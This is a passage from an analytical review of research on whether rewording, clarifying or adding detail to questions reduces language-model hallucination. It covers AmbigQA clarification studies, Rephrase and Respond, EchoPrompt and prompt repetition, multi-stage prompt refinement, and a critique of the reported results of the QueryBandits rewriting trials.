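The study has some weaknesses. Fourteen of the questions referred to answer options that the models couldn't see, so even their "complete" versions lacked necessary information. With those questions excluded, the error rate among attempted answers was still higher for the incomplete versions (49%) than for the complete ones (34%). The omissions are also unusually obvious. No one could identify "this chief", whereas a question about the snake in The Jungle Book looks complete to someone who has only one film in mind.

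A vague question may be less likely to cause false statements when the model works from documents. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. The researchers removed details such as dates and places from the questions and replaced technical terms with general ones, such as "pain relievers" for "NSAIDs". The agents' reports then covered much less of what the original questions required.

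However, the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them did not change significantly. With all the details removed, it fell by 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and rose by 0.5 points for DR Tulu, a smaller model trained for research. This measure doesn't count invented claims that have no citation, so Wen and colleagues' conclusion that vague questions don't lead to more hallucination is too broad. But the results do suggest that a report can miss what the user wanted without its citations becoming less reliable.

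### Resolving the ambiguity

Several researchers have tested the opposite change, making an unclear question clear. Huang and colleagues used a small Qwen3 model to find underspecified questions in four benchmarks. The model flagged between 16% and 53% of the questions, although its labels matched expert labels only 77% of the time in a separate test. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the flagged questions, and each answered the questions the other had rewritten.

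After models rewrote the questions to add detail, GPT-4o's average score on a set of Google search questions rose from 58 to 73, and Gemini's rose from 55 to 68, on a 100-point scale for agreement with the reference answers. The averages also rose on the other three benchmarks. The rewriting models had seen the reference answers, so these gains are an upper limit on what a user could expect from adding detail.

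Some of the original answers marked wrong weren't hallucinations either. One question asked who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". Those are two different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner. The reference answer was Mendelssohn, so Gemini got no credit for naming Wagner.

In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) provide a way to separate false answers from true answers to a question the user didn't mean. They used AmbigQA, a set of Google search questions for which people had listed the possible readings and the answer to each. For each ambiguous question, they chose one reading at random as the user's meaning, then tested models on the original question and on a clarified version. The figures below also include questions with only one reading, which made up about 40% of the set.

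| Model | Original question: intended answer | Original question: correct on any reading | Clarified question: intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 33.9% | 44.8% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 33.1% | 43.2% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 40.1% | 52.4% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 75.6% | 68.7% |

Clarifying the questions made Gemini much more likely to give the intended answer but barely helped the smaller Qwen3 model. Baan and colleagues conclude that some models can't use a clarification because they lack the relevant facts.

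The table also shows that more useful answers aren't always less hallucinated. About 24% of Gemini's answers to the original questions were wrong on every listed reading, while about 31% of its answers to the clarified questions were wrong. The other three models also gave wrong answers more often when the questions were clarified. This is probably because a model can answer an ambiguous question for the reading it knows best, while a clarified question may require a more obscure fact. But an answer that is true only of the 2016 film can still mislead the user if the model doesn't mention the film.

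### Asking the user

Models could resolve ambiguity by asking what the user means, but they often don't. Su and Cardie tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on AmbigQA. When asked whether questions were ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones but also flagged many clear ones. When simply given the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, included a clarifying question in no more than about 5% of their replies. Models ask more often when a detail is obviously missing, as in the tests by Sadi and colleagues.

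Instructing a model to ask more clarifying questions doesn't necessarily make its final answers more accurate. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA with a simulated user who had one reading of each question in mind. The user answered relevant clarifying questions and corrected any wrong assumptions in the model's answers. Telling GPT-5.4 to ask about ambiguities reduced wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but final accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. Conversations also more than doubled in length, with many repeated or irrelevant questions.

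The simulated user resolved the ambiguity in both conditions, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show that clarification is useless. Without the instruction, the model usually guessed first and the user corrected it afterwards. Asking first meant that the user saw fewer answers to the wrong question along the way. Even with a user ready to correct its assumptions, GPT-5.4 got more than a third of its final answers wrong, which suggests that many of the remaining errors came from missing knowledge.

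A clarifying question also has to target the right detail. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward (past losses that can reduce future taxes), and the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. One model asked for "more context", the user repeated the request, and the model gave the wrong figure. Another model, trained to ask more informative questions, asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly.

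*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) found a similar problem in a game where a model must identify an object from someone's description. Only 42% of the clarifying questions from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model were relevant to the task, and people's answers did not improve its performance.

Abstaining can remove more errors than clarifying. Baan and colleagues also showed models ten of their own answers to a question, then let them answer, ask or abstain. In one version, the smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 33% to 60%, mainly because it abstained on many questions it would have got wrong. Clarified questions had raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

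### The Boston Tea Party question under four definitions

The four definitions of comprehensibility rank the Boston Tea Party questions differently.

| Definition | Result |
|---|---|
| Easy for people to read | "Who owned the ships…" (94) beats "Which individuals possessed the ships…" (63) and "Which American merchant owned the ship Dartmouth…" (61) |
| Easy for the model to process | The ranking depends on the model and the measure |
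| Same answer to every wording | There is no ranking of single prompts |
| One determinate question | "Which American merchant owned the ship Dartmouth…" is the most specific |

Even with the two questions that cover all the ships, the one that is harder to read is slightly more determinate. "Which individuals possessed the ships…" rules out an answer about companies, because it specifies "individuals". "Who owned the ships…" leaves open whether the user wants names or only a general description. The model's false answer contained no owners' names.

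There is less evidence for measures taken from inside the model. Rawte and colleagues' attribution method ranked a paraphrase beginning "Who were the owners" above the version with "possessed", but they didn't report a score for the question about the Dartmouth. Perplexity might rank that question lower because of the ship's name.

By Kunievsky and Evans's definition, a model should give the same answer to both questions about all the ships and a different answer to the one about the Dartmouth. However, consistent answers wouldn't show that the user's question was fully specified. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on underspecified programming tasks, sampling ten solutions to each. On average, the solutions were 2.8 times as inconsistent as those for the original tasks, but the models still settled on a single interpretation of many underspecified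 tasks.

The question about the Dartmouth is the most specific of the three, but it assumes that one American merchant owned the ship. By Carp's account, colonists owned at least a share of each ship, so the Dartmouth may have had several owners, and the model's own answer named a partnership. The word "American" doesn't make the question more specific, since the name Dartmouth already identifies the ship, but it reveals that the owner wasn't British, which is what the model had got wrong.

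## Rewording a question versus adding information to it

"Which American merchant owned the ship Dartmouth in the Boston Tea Party?" is a narrower question than "Who owned the ships in the Boston Tea Party?" A full answer to the original covers the owners of all three ships, but the rewritten question can be answered without mentioning John Rowe or the other two ships. The rewritten question also states that the owner was American, which rules out the model's original mistake.

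Rawte and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrite introduces "additional context", but they also use the rewrite to illustrate the benefits of formality and concreteness. The example has only one answer to each question, so it can't show whether the wording or the added information made the difference.

### A test for paraphrases

To isolate the effect of wording, a rewrite has to meet three conditions:

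1. The correct answer stays the same.
2. The new version adds no fact that narrows down the possible answers.
3. The meaning is equal in both directions, so a complete answer to either question also answers the other.

All three conditions are necessary. "Was Obama born on an even day?" and "Was Obama born on an odd day?" meet the third condition but have opposite correct answers. "Was Lincoln born in February?" and "Was Obama born in August?" have the same correct answer, yes, but are about different people. The table applies the conditions to four rewrites of the question about the ships.

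| Rewritten question | Same correct answer | No clue about the owners | Equal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who were the owners of the ships in the Boston Tea Party?" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Which Americans owned the ships in the Boston Tea Party?" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Who owned the Dartmouth in the Boston Tea Party?" | No | Yes | No |
| "Which American merchant owned the ship Dartmouth…" | No | No | No |

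The rewrite in the second row assumes that all the owners were American, as the Boston Tea Party Ships & Museum states. Carp says only that colonists were part-owners, and if there were other owners, that rewrite would fail all three conditions. Asking a model all four questions many times would show whether the wording, the nationality or the focus on one ship improved the answer.

An instruction to admit ignorance is a different kind of change. Adding "say so if you don't know" to the question about the ships makes "I don't know" an acceptable reply, but it doesn't clarify who or what the user means. *HalluScore* (2026), a hallucination benchmark, doesn't count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the answer expresses uncertainty. Under that rule, the instruction could reduce hallucination without producing more right answers.

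### How researchers check that the meaning is the same

The easiest check is to convert both questions into embeddings and calculate their cosine similarity. This mostly measures whether the questions are about similar things, so it can miss a one-word change that alters the answer. In an example from *Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), Vicuna, a small open model, reworded a puzzle beginning "Yesterday was April 30, 2021" and changed "yesterday" to "today", which moves the answer by a day. The two versions would probably still score as nearly identical, while a faithful paraphrase in different words might score lower.

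An entailment model can check whether each version follows from the other. "An American merchant owned the Dartmouth" implies that someone owned the Dartmouth, but the reverse doesn't hold, so a two-way check should detect the added nationality. Rawte and colleagues (2024) checked only whether the paraphrase followed from the original, which can catch added details but not lost ones. Entailment models also have trouble with questions, which are neither true nor false. A model that has learned that the owners were American may also classify "American" as already implied.

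LLM judges are more flexible, but their verdicts depend on their instructions. *OAT-Rephrase* (2025), which rewords training examples, has its judge check only whether the correct answer stays the same. One of its examples gives the sentence "The woman hired a lawyer" and asks whether the more likely cause is that she decided to sue her employer or that she decided to run for office. Changing the sentence to "After losing her job, the woman hired a lawyer" would make the correct answer much easier to guess but would not change it, so a judge following those instructions should accept the new wording.

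Researchers usually check the other methods against human judgement, but people also disagree with each other, as the two who checked Liang and colleagues' rewordings did. People who already know the answer may also fail to notice that a word in the question reveals it.

### Rephrase and Respond

In *Rephrase and Respond*, Deng and colleagues argue that models misread questions that seem clear to people. GPT-4 sometimes denied that Mother Teresa was born in an even month, although she was born in August, the eighth month. Its explanations suggested that it sometimes took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days.

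"Rephrase and Respond" has a model rewrite the question. In the one-step form, the user adds "Rephrase and expand the question, and respond." In the two-step form, the first prompt asks a model to rephrase and expand the question while keeping all its information. The second prompt gives both versions to the same model or a different one, and tells it to use its answer to the new version to answer the original. Both forms ask the model to "expand" the question, which may lead it to add information.

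The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in October 2023 with the original questions and with the one-step form.

| Task | Original | One-step form |
|---|---|---|
| Was this person born on an even day? | 54% | 93% |
| In an even month? | 58% | 84% |
| In an even year? | 57% | 90% |
| Which of two people is older? | 98% | 100% |
| Common-sense questions | 84% | 85% |
| Working out dates | 70% | 76% |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 80% | 85% |
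| Join the last letters of two words | 52% | 99% |
| Join the last letters of four words | 21% | 87% |
| Is the coin still heads up? | 75% | 99% |

Average accuracy rose from 65% to 90%. Four differently worded versions of the instruction produced averages of 87% to 89%, so the effect didn't depend on one particular wording. Vicuna gained much less than GPT-4, and Vicuna and GPT-3.5 both did slightly worse on the sports questions.

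The largest gains have little to do with invented facts. Joining letters and tracking a coin require no factual knowledge. The birthday questions do, but GPT-4 had supplied the list of 105 famous people and their birth dates, so the questions tested it on facts it could already produce. In all four printed failures on the even-day questions, GPT-4 gave the correct birth date but still answered wrongly.

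A test with Chinese idioms was closer to pure recall. GPT-4 had to supply the missing first character of well-known four-character idioms. Its accuracy rose from 32.4% to 35.2%, or three more correct answers out of 105.

Later tests found smaller or less reliable benefits. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried the method on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using two tasks on which it had worked well for GPT-4:

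| Task | Original | One-step form | Two-step form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters | 30.0% | 39.5% | 44.5% |
| Is the coin still heads up? | 56.1% | 58.5% | 77.2% |

Only the two-step form helped much on the coin task, and neither form brought the model close to GPT-4's near-perfect scores. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* tests Rephrase and Respond and five other techniques on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The conclusion in its title is about the techniques as a group, but it is a reason not to expect every model to improve as much as GPT-4 did.

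### Clearer wording, added information or extra computation

Deng and colleagues attribute the gains to clearer questions, and some of their examples support this. Without rephrasing, GPT-4's answer described Obama's birthday, 4 August, as "an even date but an odd day" and added that people don't usually call dates "even days". A rewrite that specifies the day of the month removes that confusion.

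Other rewrites supply facts. One task asks whether the sentence "Amari Cooper scored a touchdown" is plausible. GPT-4's rewrite adds that Cooper is "known for playing football", which almost answers the question. If a different model then answers, it has received information it may have lacked. When GPT-4 rewrote questions for Vicuna, Vicuna's accuracy on five tasks was 4 to 5 percentage points higher than with its own rewrites. GPT-4's versions may have been clearer, more informative or both.

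A short definition can account for much of the effect. Yu and colleagues at Meta found that adding "Flip means reverse" and a request for a yes-or-no answer raised accuracy on the coin task from 56.1% to 66.8%, without the model rephrasing the question. That is about half the gain from the two-step form.

The rewriting step also gives a model more computation before it answers. GPT-4 began its reply with "No" to all six of the original even-day questions that Deng and colleagues print, which was correct only for Leonardo da Vinci and Beethoven. For Kanye West, it answered no and then gave his birthday as 8 June, "which is an even day". After rephrasing the question, it gave the date first and then concluded that the answer was yes. Since each token depends on the ones before it, writing the date first could have fixed the mistake even if the original question had been clear.

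The coin examples are similar. In the one-step form, GPT-4 worked through the flips one at a time before answering. In the two-step form, its final answer was a single word, but one of the rewritten questions already contained part of the solution, namely that the first flip turned the coin from heads to tails.

Many later comparisons don't separate these effects either. *ORPP* (2025) uses a "Rephrase" baseline whose prompt instructs the model to make the question easier to understand and then solve it step by step. A gain from that prompt could come entirely from the second instruction.

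*EchoPrompt* (Mekala, Razeghi and Singh, 2023) provides the most informative comparison. It gave code-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, worked examples that restate the question before answering it. The restatement was either an exact copy or one of three kinds of rewording. *EchoPrompt* also tested the rewordings with the original question removed. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across five sets of arithmetic and reading questions. These averages are calculated from the paper's scores for prompts without step-by-step reasoning.

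| Restatement | Original and restatement together | Restatement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | +6.1 | – |
| Compound sentences | +5.7 | +1.0 |
| Short, simple sentences | +5.7 | +0.1 |
| Question before the background | +3.8 | −15.7 |

An exact copy helped at least as much as any rewording, although it is no clearer than the original and adds no facts. The reworded versions helped little on their own. Some had lost information, particularly those that put the question first, so the last column may understate the value of a careful paraphrase. That column is still evidence against the idea that simpler sentences caused the improvement.

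It mattered little whether the model wrote the restatement itself. When Mekala and colleagues supplied the restatement in the prompt instead, accuracy stayed within two percentage points in a comparison that included step-by-step reasoning. The benefit seems to come from having two versions of the question. Output length also seems to explain the Llama 2 results poorly, because the one-step form produced more text than the two-step form on both tasks and was less accurate.

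Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) suggest in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* why repeating a prompt might help. A model usually processes each token using only the tokens before it, so it processes the start of a prompt without using the end. When the prompt appears twice, the model can use the whole first copy when processing the second. Across seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help.

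The biggest gains from repetition were on tasks that the researchers designed to show the effect. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. Repetition is less dependable on ordinary reasoning questions. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports that a similar technique, repeating the task word for word, reliably helped only the Llama 3 models. The largest gain for any other model was 2%, for Claude 3 Opus, and was not statistically significant.

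Some evidence suggests that wording can matter without extra computation or a second copy of the question. In *MMAU-Pro* (2025), a benchmark of questions about audio recordings, Qwen3 and GPT-4o reworded the questions and two smaller models answered them. One model's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 41.3% with GPT-4o's wording, and the other's from 43.4% to 48.6%. *MMAU-Pro* attributes this to familiar patterns in model-written text, which is not the same as clarity. The rewording models may also have added hints.

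The benefits of extra computation should be smaller for models that already reason before they answer. Leviathan and colleagues found that when models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt significantly helped in 5 of 28 tests, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the rest. They note that models trained to reason often restate part of the request anyway. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* that telling reasoning models to think step by step brought only marginal gains and took 20–80% more time. If extra computation caused most of GPT-4's improvement in 2023, Rephrase and Respond should help reasoning models much less.

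Restating questions that depend on factual knowledge made almost no difference, even for the older model. Code-davinci-002 scored 74.8% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require background facts. It scored 75.3% when it repeated the question and 74.5% when it reworded it. Along with the idiom result, this suggests that restating a question mostly helps a model use information that is in the prompt or easy to recall.

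### Multi-stage Prompt Refinement

Rephrase and Respond measures right answers on set tasks. Shim, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-stage Prompt Refinement for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, tried to measure hallucination directly. Their method uses small models, with two to seven billion parameters, to repair a prompt before a language model answers it:

1. Correct the punctuation and capitals, so that "what is the caPital of fRAnce?" becomes "What is the capital of France?"
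2. Correct spelling, grammar and misused terms, such as "GAM" for "GAN", a type of neural network.
3. Paraphrase vague wording. "Tell me about transformers" might become "Can you explain how Transformer-based neural networks work?"
4. Write descriptions of unclear terms, such as a sentence explaining that "ViT" stands for Vision Transformer, a model for recognizing images. The small model also judges whether the descriptions are sufficient.
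5. Rank the descriptions by perplexity and add the most predictable ones to the prompt.

The first two steps usually produce a true paraphrase, if the corrected term is the one the user intended. The third may not, because someone who asks about transformers could mean the films or the electrical devices. The fourth adds information. Ranking by perplexity doesn't show whether that information is true, since a false description can also be predictable.

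Shim and colleagues tested the method on badly formed Google queries and on three standard sets of questions, after adding errors of increasing severity. GPT-3.5 graded each answer from 0 (no hallucination) to 1 (complete fabrication).

| Questions | No refinement | After refinement, average | Separate table of prompts with added errors, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google queries | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
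| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 0.67 | 0.41 | not given |

The first two columns of scores show a large improvement, but the last column casts doubt on it. It is unclear whether the scores in the last column are from before or after refinement, because the caption refers to both but the table has only one score for each level of error. According to the text, these scores illustrate how much harm the added errors did. If they are for unrefined prompts, refinement made no real difference to the Google queries and made the answers to the other two sets worse.

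Shim and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Version | Hallucination score |
|---|---|
| No refinement | 0.30 |
| Full method | 0.14 |
| Without descriptions | 0.20 |
| Without cleaning (steps 1 to 3) | 0.24 |
| Without ranking | 0.21 |

On these figures, cleaning alone reduces the score by 0.10 and descriptions alone reduce it by 0.06, which together make up the full reduction of 0.16. This is some evidence that changes in wording help without added descriptions. But "cleaning" includes the paraphrasing step, which can choose a meaning for the user, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of correcting spelling and grammar. The version without ranking scored slightly worse than the version with no descriptions, which would mean that adding poorly chosen information is worse than adding none, if such a tiny difference is real.

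Shim and colleagues also don't explain why the unrefined score is 0.30 here but between 0.67 and 0.84 in the main results. They use one older model as the judge and don't report how many answers were right, wrong or abstentions. The split between cleaning and descriptions is therefore tentative at best.

### When the cause of a better answer matters

For a single question, users can reasonably want a better answer without caring why it is better, if they have true information to add. For example, someone who knows that the Dartmouth's owner was American should include that fact.

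But many users won't know the missing detail, which may be why they are asking. Someone who had read the Massachusetts Historical Society's page about "three British ships" might ask "Which British company owned the Dartmouth?" That question is just as specific as the one that Rawte and colleagues recommend, but it invites the false answer. Having the model supply the detail doesn't avoid the problem, because the model would need to recall the owner's nationality, which it got wrong in the first place.

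Mistakes in a rewrite can also go unnoticed when the final answer is correct. GPT-3.5 reworded a question about whether Abraham Lincoln was born in an even month, asking instead whether the month had an even number of days. The answer to both questions is yes, because Lincoln was born in February 1809, and February is the second month and had 28 days that year. The same mistake would give the wrong answer for Barack Obama, who was born in August, because August is the eighth month but has 31 days. In *DocThinker* (2025), a model that answers questions about scanned documents misspelled an author's name in its rewritten question and still gave the correct answer.

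The cause of the improvement also determines what advice to give. If it comes mainly from added facts, users will benefit from including what they know and looking up what they don't, but will gain little from polishing the sentence. If it comes from extra computation, a model that reasons before answering may provide the same benefit without any rewriting. If it comes from asking an easier question, users may not get what they wanted, since a better answer about the Dartmouth doesn't tell them who owned the Eleanor.

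## Trials in which prompts are rewritten and hallucinations counted

The most direct way to test the advice is to rewrite many questions, give a model both versions and compare the errors. *No One Size Fits All* describes the largest trial of this kind, QueryBandits, run by the J.P. Morgan group that wrote *What Makes a Good Query?* The group tested 16 scenarios of about 1,050 questions each, drawn from 13 question sets, three of which were used in two formats. GPT-4o both rewrote the questions and answered them.

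### Five rewrites and a program that chooses among them

The rewriting model saw only the question and followed one of five instructions:

1. *Paraphrase*: reword the question for clarity without adding or removing information.
2. *Simplify*: remove nested clauses and use short, concrete phrasing.
3. *Disambiguate*: replace vague pronouns and time expressions with explicit ones.
4. *Define terms*: explain jargon in parentheses.
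5. *Expand*: make implicit context explicit, such as the period, the place or the units.

Paraphrasing and simplifying should keep the information in a prompt the same, while disambiguating, defining and expanding can add some. But GPT-4o had no way to ask what the user meant. For those last three kinds of rewrite, its instructions were to insert a placeholder such as "ENTITY" or "TIMEFRAME" wherever it couldn't work out a missing detail. A vague question could therefore gain a placeholder without becoming any clearer.

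The group also tested programs that learn which rewrite to use. The method is a contextual bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing five slot machines with unknown payouts has to divide the coins between trying them all and playing the one that has paid best so far. In the contextual version, the gambler gets clues before each coin about which machine is likely to pay. Here the machines are the five rewrites, the payout is a score for the answer, and the clues are 17 yes-or-no features of the question, such as whether it contains a rare word. For each question:

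1. GPT-4o labels the features.
2. The learner predicts the score that each rewrite would earn and picks one.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the question and answers the new version.
4. A program scores the answer.
5. The learner updates its prediction for the rewrite it picked. It never finds out what the other four would have earned.

The best-performing learner makes its choice by Thompson sampling. For each rewrite *a*, it keeps an estimated weight for every feature and a measure of how uncertain that weight is. It draws a random set of plausible weights, θ̃, and picks the rewrite with the highest predicted score:

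$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; x^\top \tilde\theta_a$$

Here *x* is the list of features, so the product is the sum of the weights for the features the question has. Suppose the weights drawn for "define terms" are 0.5 for a clearly stated purpose and 0.2 for a rare word. A question with only those two features gets a predicted score of 0.7. The weights for a rarely tried rewrite are very uncertain, so a random draw is sometimes high enough that the learner tries the rewrite again.

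The score is the same weighted mix of an LLM judge's verdict, text similarity and word overlap as in *What Makes a Good Query?* When the group compared the scores with human labels for 1,000 answers, correct answers scored higher than incorrect ones about 97% of the time. The score still doesn't distinguish a false statement from an abstention.

The paper's main example also shows how loosely it uses "hallucination". GPT-4o counted 8 integers between 6 and 74/5 (14.8), but the reference answer was 9. The reference answer includes 6 itself, and GPT-4o's answer is correct if "between" excludes 6. The expanded question resolved this ambiguity by stating the bounds explicitly, and GPT-4o then answered 9.

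### Fixed rewrites made little difference or did harm

The table shows the average accuracy printed in the paper, and how often each method scored higher than no rewrite on the same question.

| Method | Average accuracy | Win rate against no rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 0.681 | – |
| Paraphrase | 0.682 | 44.9% |
| Simplify | 0.682 | 50.1% |
| Disambiguate | 0.661 | 42.4% |
| Define terms | 0.658 | 38.2% |
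| Expand | 0.619 | 27.2% |
| Best learner that ignores the features | 0.756 | 86.5% |
| Best learner that uses the features | 0.766 | 87.5% |

Paraphrasing or simplifying every question made almost no difference on average. Simplifying raised the score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 0.807 to 0.834 but lowered it on a set of mathematics questions from 0.700 to 0.678. Expanding the questions lowered scores the most, particularly on some multiple-choice questions. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 0.735 to 0.553, possibly because the added wording no longer fitted the answer options. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the score fell only from 0.658 to 0.654.

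These results are evidence against having a model try to improve every prompt automatically. They don't show that adding detail is a bad idea, because a user who adds a date usually knows it, whereas GPT-4o had to infer the date from the question or leave a placeholder.

The best learner's 87.5% win rate counts how often the score rose, while its gain of 8.5 percentage points is the average size of the change. Any increase in score is a win, however small. If two answers are both right and one shares an extra word with the reference, it wins. When an answer goes from wrong to right, the judge's verdict alone adds 0.6, so correcting about 14% of the answers would be enough to raise the average by 0.085. Most of the wins must therefore have been much smaller improvements. The 42.6% by which the learner "outperforms" paraphrasing in the paper's abstract is only the difference between their win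 rates.

### Why the learners seem to beat every rewrite they use

The results for learners that ignore the features are puzzling. Without the features, a learner can't match rewrites to questions, so it can't be expected to do better than always using the best single rewrite for each scenario, which gives an average accuracy of 0.689. Yet EXP3, which ignores the features, has a reported accuracy of 0.756 and beats every fixed rewrite in all 16 scenarios. According to the paper, such learners effectively settled on one rewrite in 13 of 15 runs.

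The paper doesn't explain this in its main text or appendix, but the printed numbers suggest an answer. The paper also reports each method's regret, which is the best score any rewrite would have earned on a question minus the score the method earned. If "accuracy" means the average score, accuracy and regret should add up to the same total for every method in a scenario. For the fixed rewrites and no rewrite, they almost always do. On ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, the total is 0.910 or 0.911 for all six of these methods. For the best learner, it is 0.884 + 0.121 = 1.005, which is impossible because no score can exceed 1.

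The learners' totals are probably too high because their accuracy figures include a bonus for exploration. One of the paper's other measures, the "exploration-adjusted reward", adds a bonus of up to 0.1 per question for using a varied mix of rewrites. A fixed rewrite can't get this bonus. The learners' totals are too high by varying amounts, but never by more than 0.1. The best learner's exploration-adjusted reward is also 12% higher than the figure for no rewrite, almost exactly the same as its advantage in accuracy.

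Subtracting each learner's regret from the total for the fixed methods gives an estimate of its score without the bonus.

| Learner | Uses the features? | Printed accuracy | Estimate without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Yes | 0.766 | 0.67 |
| EXP3 | No | 0.756 | 0.66 |
| Thompson sampling | No | 0.722 | 0.68 |
| FTPL | No | 0.668 | 0.66 |

On these estimates, all nine learners did slightly worse than leaving the questions alone, and using the features didn't help. GPT-4o's estimated accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA is 79% with the method, below both the 81% without rewriting and the 88.8% claimed for the method. The bonus could also help explain the win rate, because if it counted towards wins, a learner would win every question on which the two answers scored the same.

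The paper instead attributes the learners' combination of high accuracy and high regret to early experiments that add regret before the learners begin to choose better. That could in principle apply to a learner that uses the features, but it can't explain how a learner without them beats the best fixed rewrite. Another table shows much lower regret for the learners than for the fixed rewrites, but regret and exploration-adjusted reward in that table add up to about 955 for every method, so its regret figures probably include the bonus too. Settling the question would require the group's raw data.

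If the learners didn't improve the answers, the paper's advice on matching rewrites to questions is also in doubt. It reports, for example, that simplifying worked best on indirect requests such as "Can you pass the salt?" and worst on questions with superlatives, where it could remove the comparison. Expanding worked worst on ambiguous questions. These patterns are plausible, but the paper describes them as correlations.

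### How the group chose the questions

The "no rewrite" score measures GPT-4o's answers to reworded benchmark questions, not the originals. The group made five rewordings of each question and kept the question only if GPT-4o answered the original correctly and got one to three of the rewordings wrong. Cho, Watson and colleagues (2025) explain in *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation*, an earlier version of the paper, that they then used one of the rewordings as the incoming question. The learner or the fixed instruction rewrote it a second time.

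This procedure left out facts that GPT-4o got right in every wording and facts that it couldn't produce even from the original question. Rewriting should have been unusually likely to help with the remaining questions, since GPT-4o had answered at least one wording of each correctly. Paraphrasing still raised the average by only 0.001. The average effect would probably be even smaller for a user's ordinary questions, many of which a model would get right or wrong regardless of wording.

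The group also ran the learners on the original benchmark wording, with "no rewrite" as a sixth option. The learners that used the features soon chose that option almost every time, and rewriting rarely improved accuracy. Cho and colleagues attribute this to memorization. The benchmarks are widely available, so GPT-4o may have been trained on the exact questions and recalled the answers, which a rewrite would disrupt.

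A selection effect could produce the same result. If these runs used questions that had passed the same filter, GPT-4o had already answered every original correctly, which left few wrong answers to fix. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could write new questions that no model has seen and keep all of them, whatever the model first answered. Neither version of the paper reports such a test.

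### Rewording a question or asking it again

In an earlier study by members of the same group, *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?*, Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite about 370,000 questions in five "radically different ways" and answer the original and each rewrite once. To control for chance, they also had it answer the original wording six times. The table gives the results for all the questions and for those that came with no passage or answer options.

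| Questions and method | Average right | Right at least once in six | Right all six times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, same wording six times | 67.9% | 78.3% | 56.4% |
| All, six different wordings | 63.9% | 79.4% | 44.3% |
| No passage or options, same wording six times | 56.1% | 67.4% | 44.2% |
| No passage or options, six different wordings | 51.2% | 67.3% | 32.9% |

The original wording produced a correct answer 68.6% of the time, and at least one of six wordings did so 79.4% of the time. Repeating the original question six times did nearly as well, so most of the gain is not evidence that rewording uncovered hidden knowledge. On questions without a passage or options, which are the closest to ordinary factual questions, the two methods differed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

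Rewording also made the average answer worse. The five new versions averaged about 63%, five or six points below the original. Some of that drop may have occurred because "radically different" rewrites are more likely to change the question's meaning. GPT-3.5 also ran at a high randomness setting. Many applications use lower settings, at which repeating a question would produce less varied answers.

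Watson and colleagues used the results to train HalluciBot, a small classifier that predicts from a question alone whether GPT-3.5 would give at least one wrong answer in six. They then tested rewriting, but mostly judged the rewrites by HalluciBot's own predictions. After a plain rewrite of every test question, the prediction changed from "will hallucinate" to "won't hallucinate" for 6.5% of questions and the other way for 3.2%. When they rewrote only the flagged questions, using HalluciBot's predictions as a guide, 30.2% changed to "won't hallucinate". Choosing the best of several guided rewrites raised this to 50.6%.

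These figures don't show that hallucinations fell. HalluciBot's predictions were right for only 69.5% of test questions, and choosing rewrites that it rates highly will improve its ratings even if the answers stay the same. The guided tests also left out the questions rated safe, so they couldn't detect whether rewriting made the answers to those questions worse.

The paper does report actual answers for multiple-choice questions, with a headline accuracy of 95.7%. However, a question counts as correct if any of up to five answers is right. Five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time on a four-option question and 97% of the time on a yes-or-no question. Plain rewriting scored 92.9% on this measure, and one version of the guided method scored 90.2%, so HalluciBot's guidance didn't reliably help.

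### Spelling and grammar

Correcting a typo comes closest to making a prompt clearer without adding information. Experiments that add typos to clean questions isolate the effect of clarity better than the method of Shim and colleagues, which also paraphrases. If the researchers don't select questions based on the model's first answers, the results also indicate how much a user could gain by correcting the same typos.

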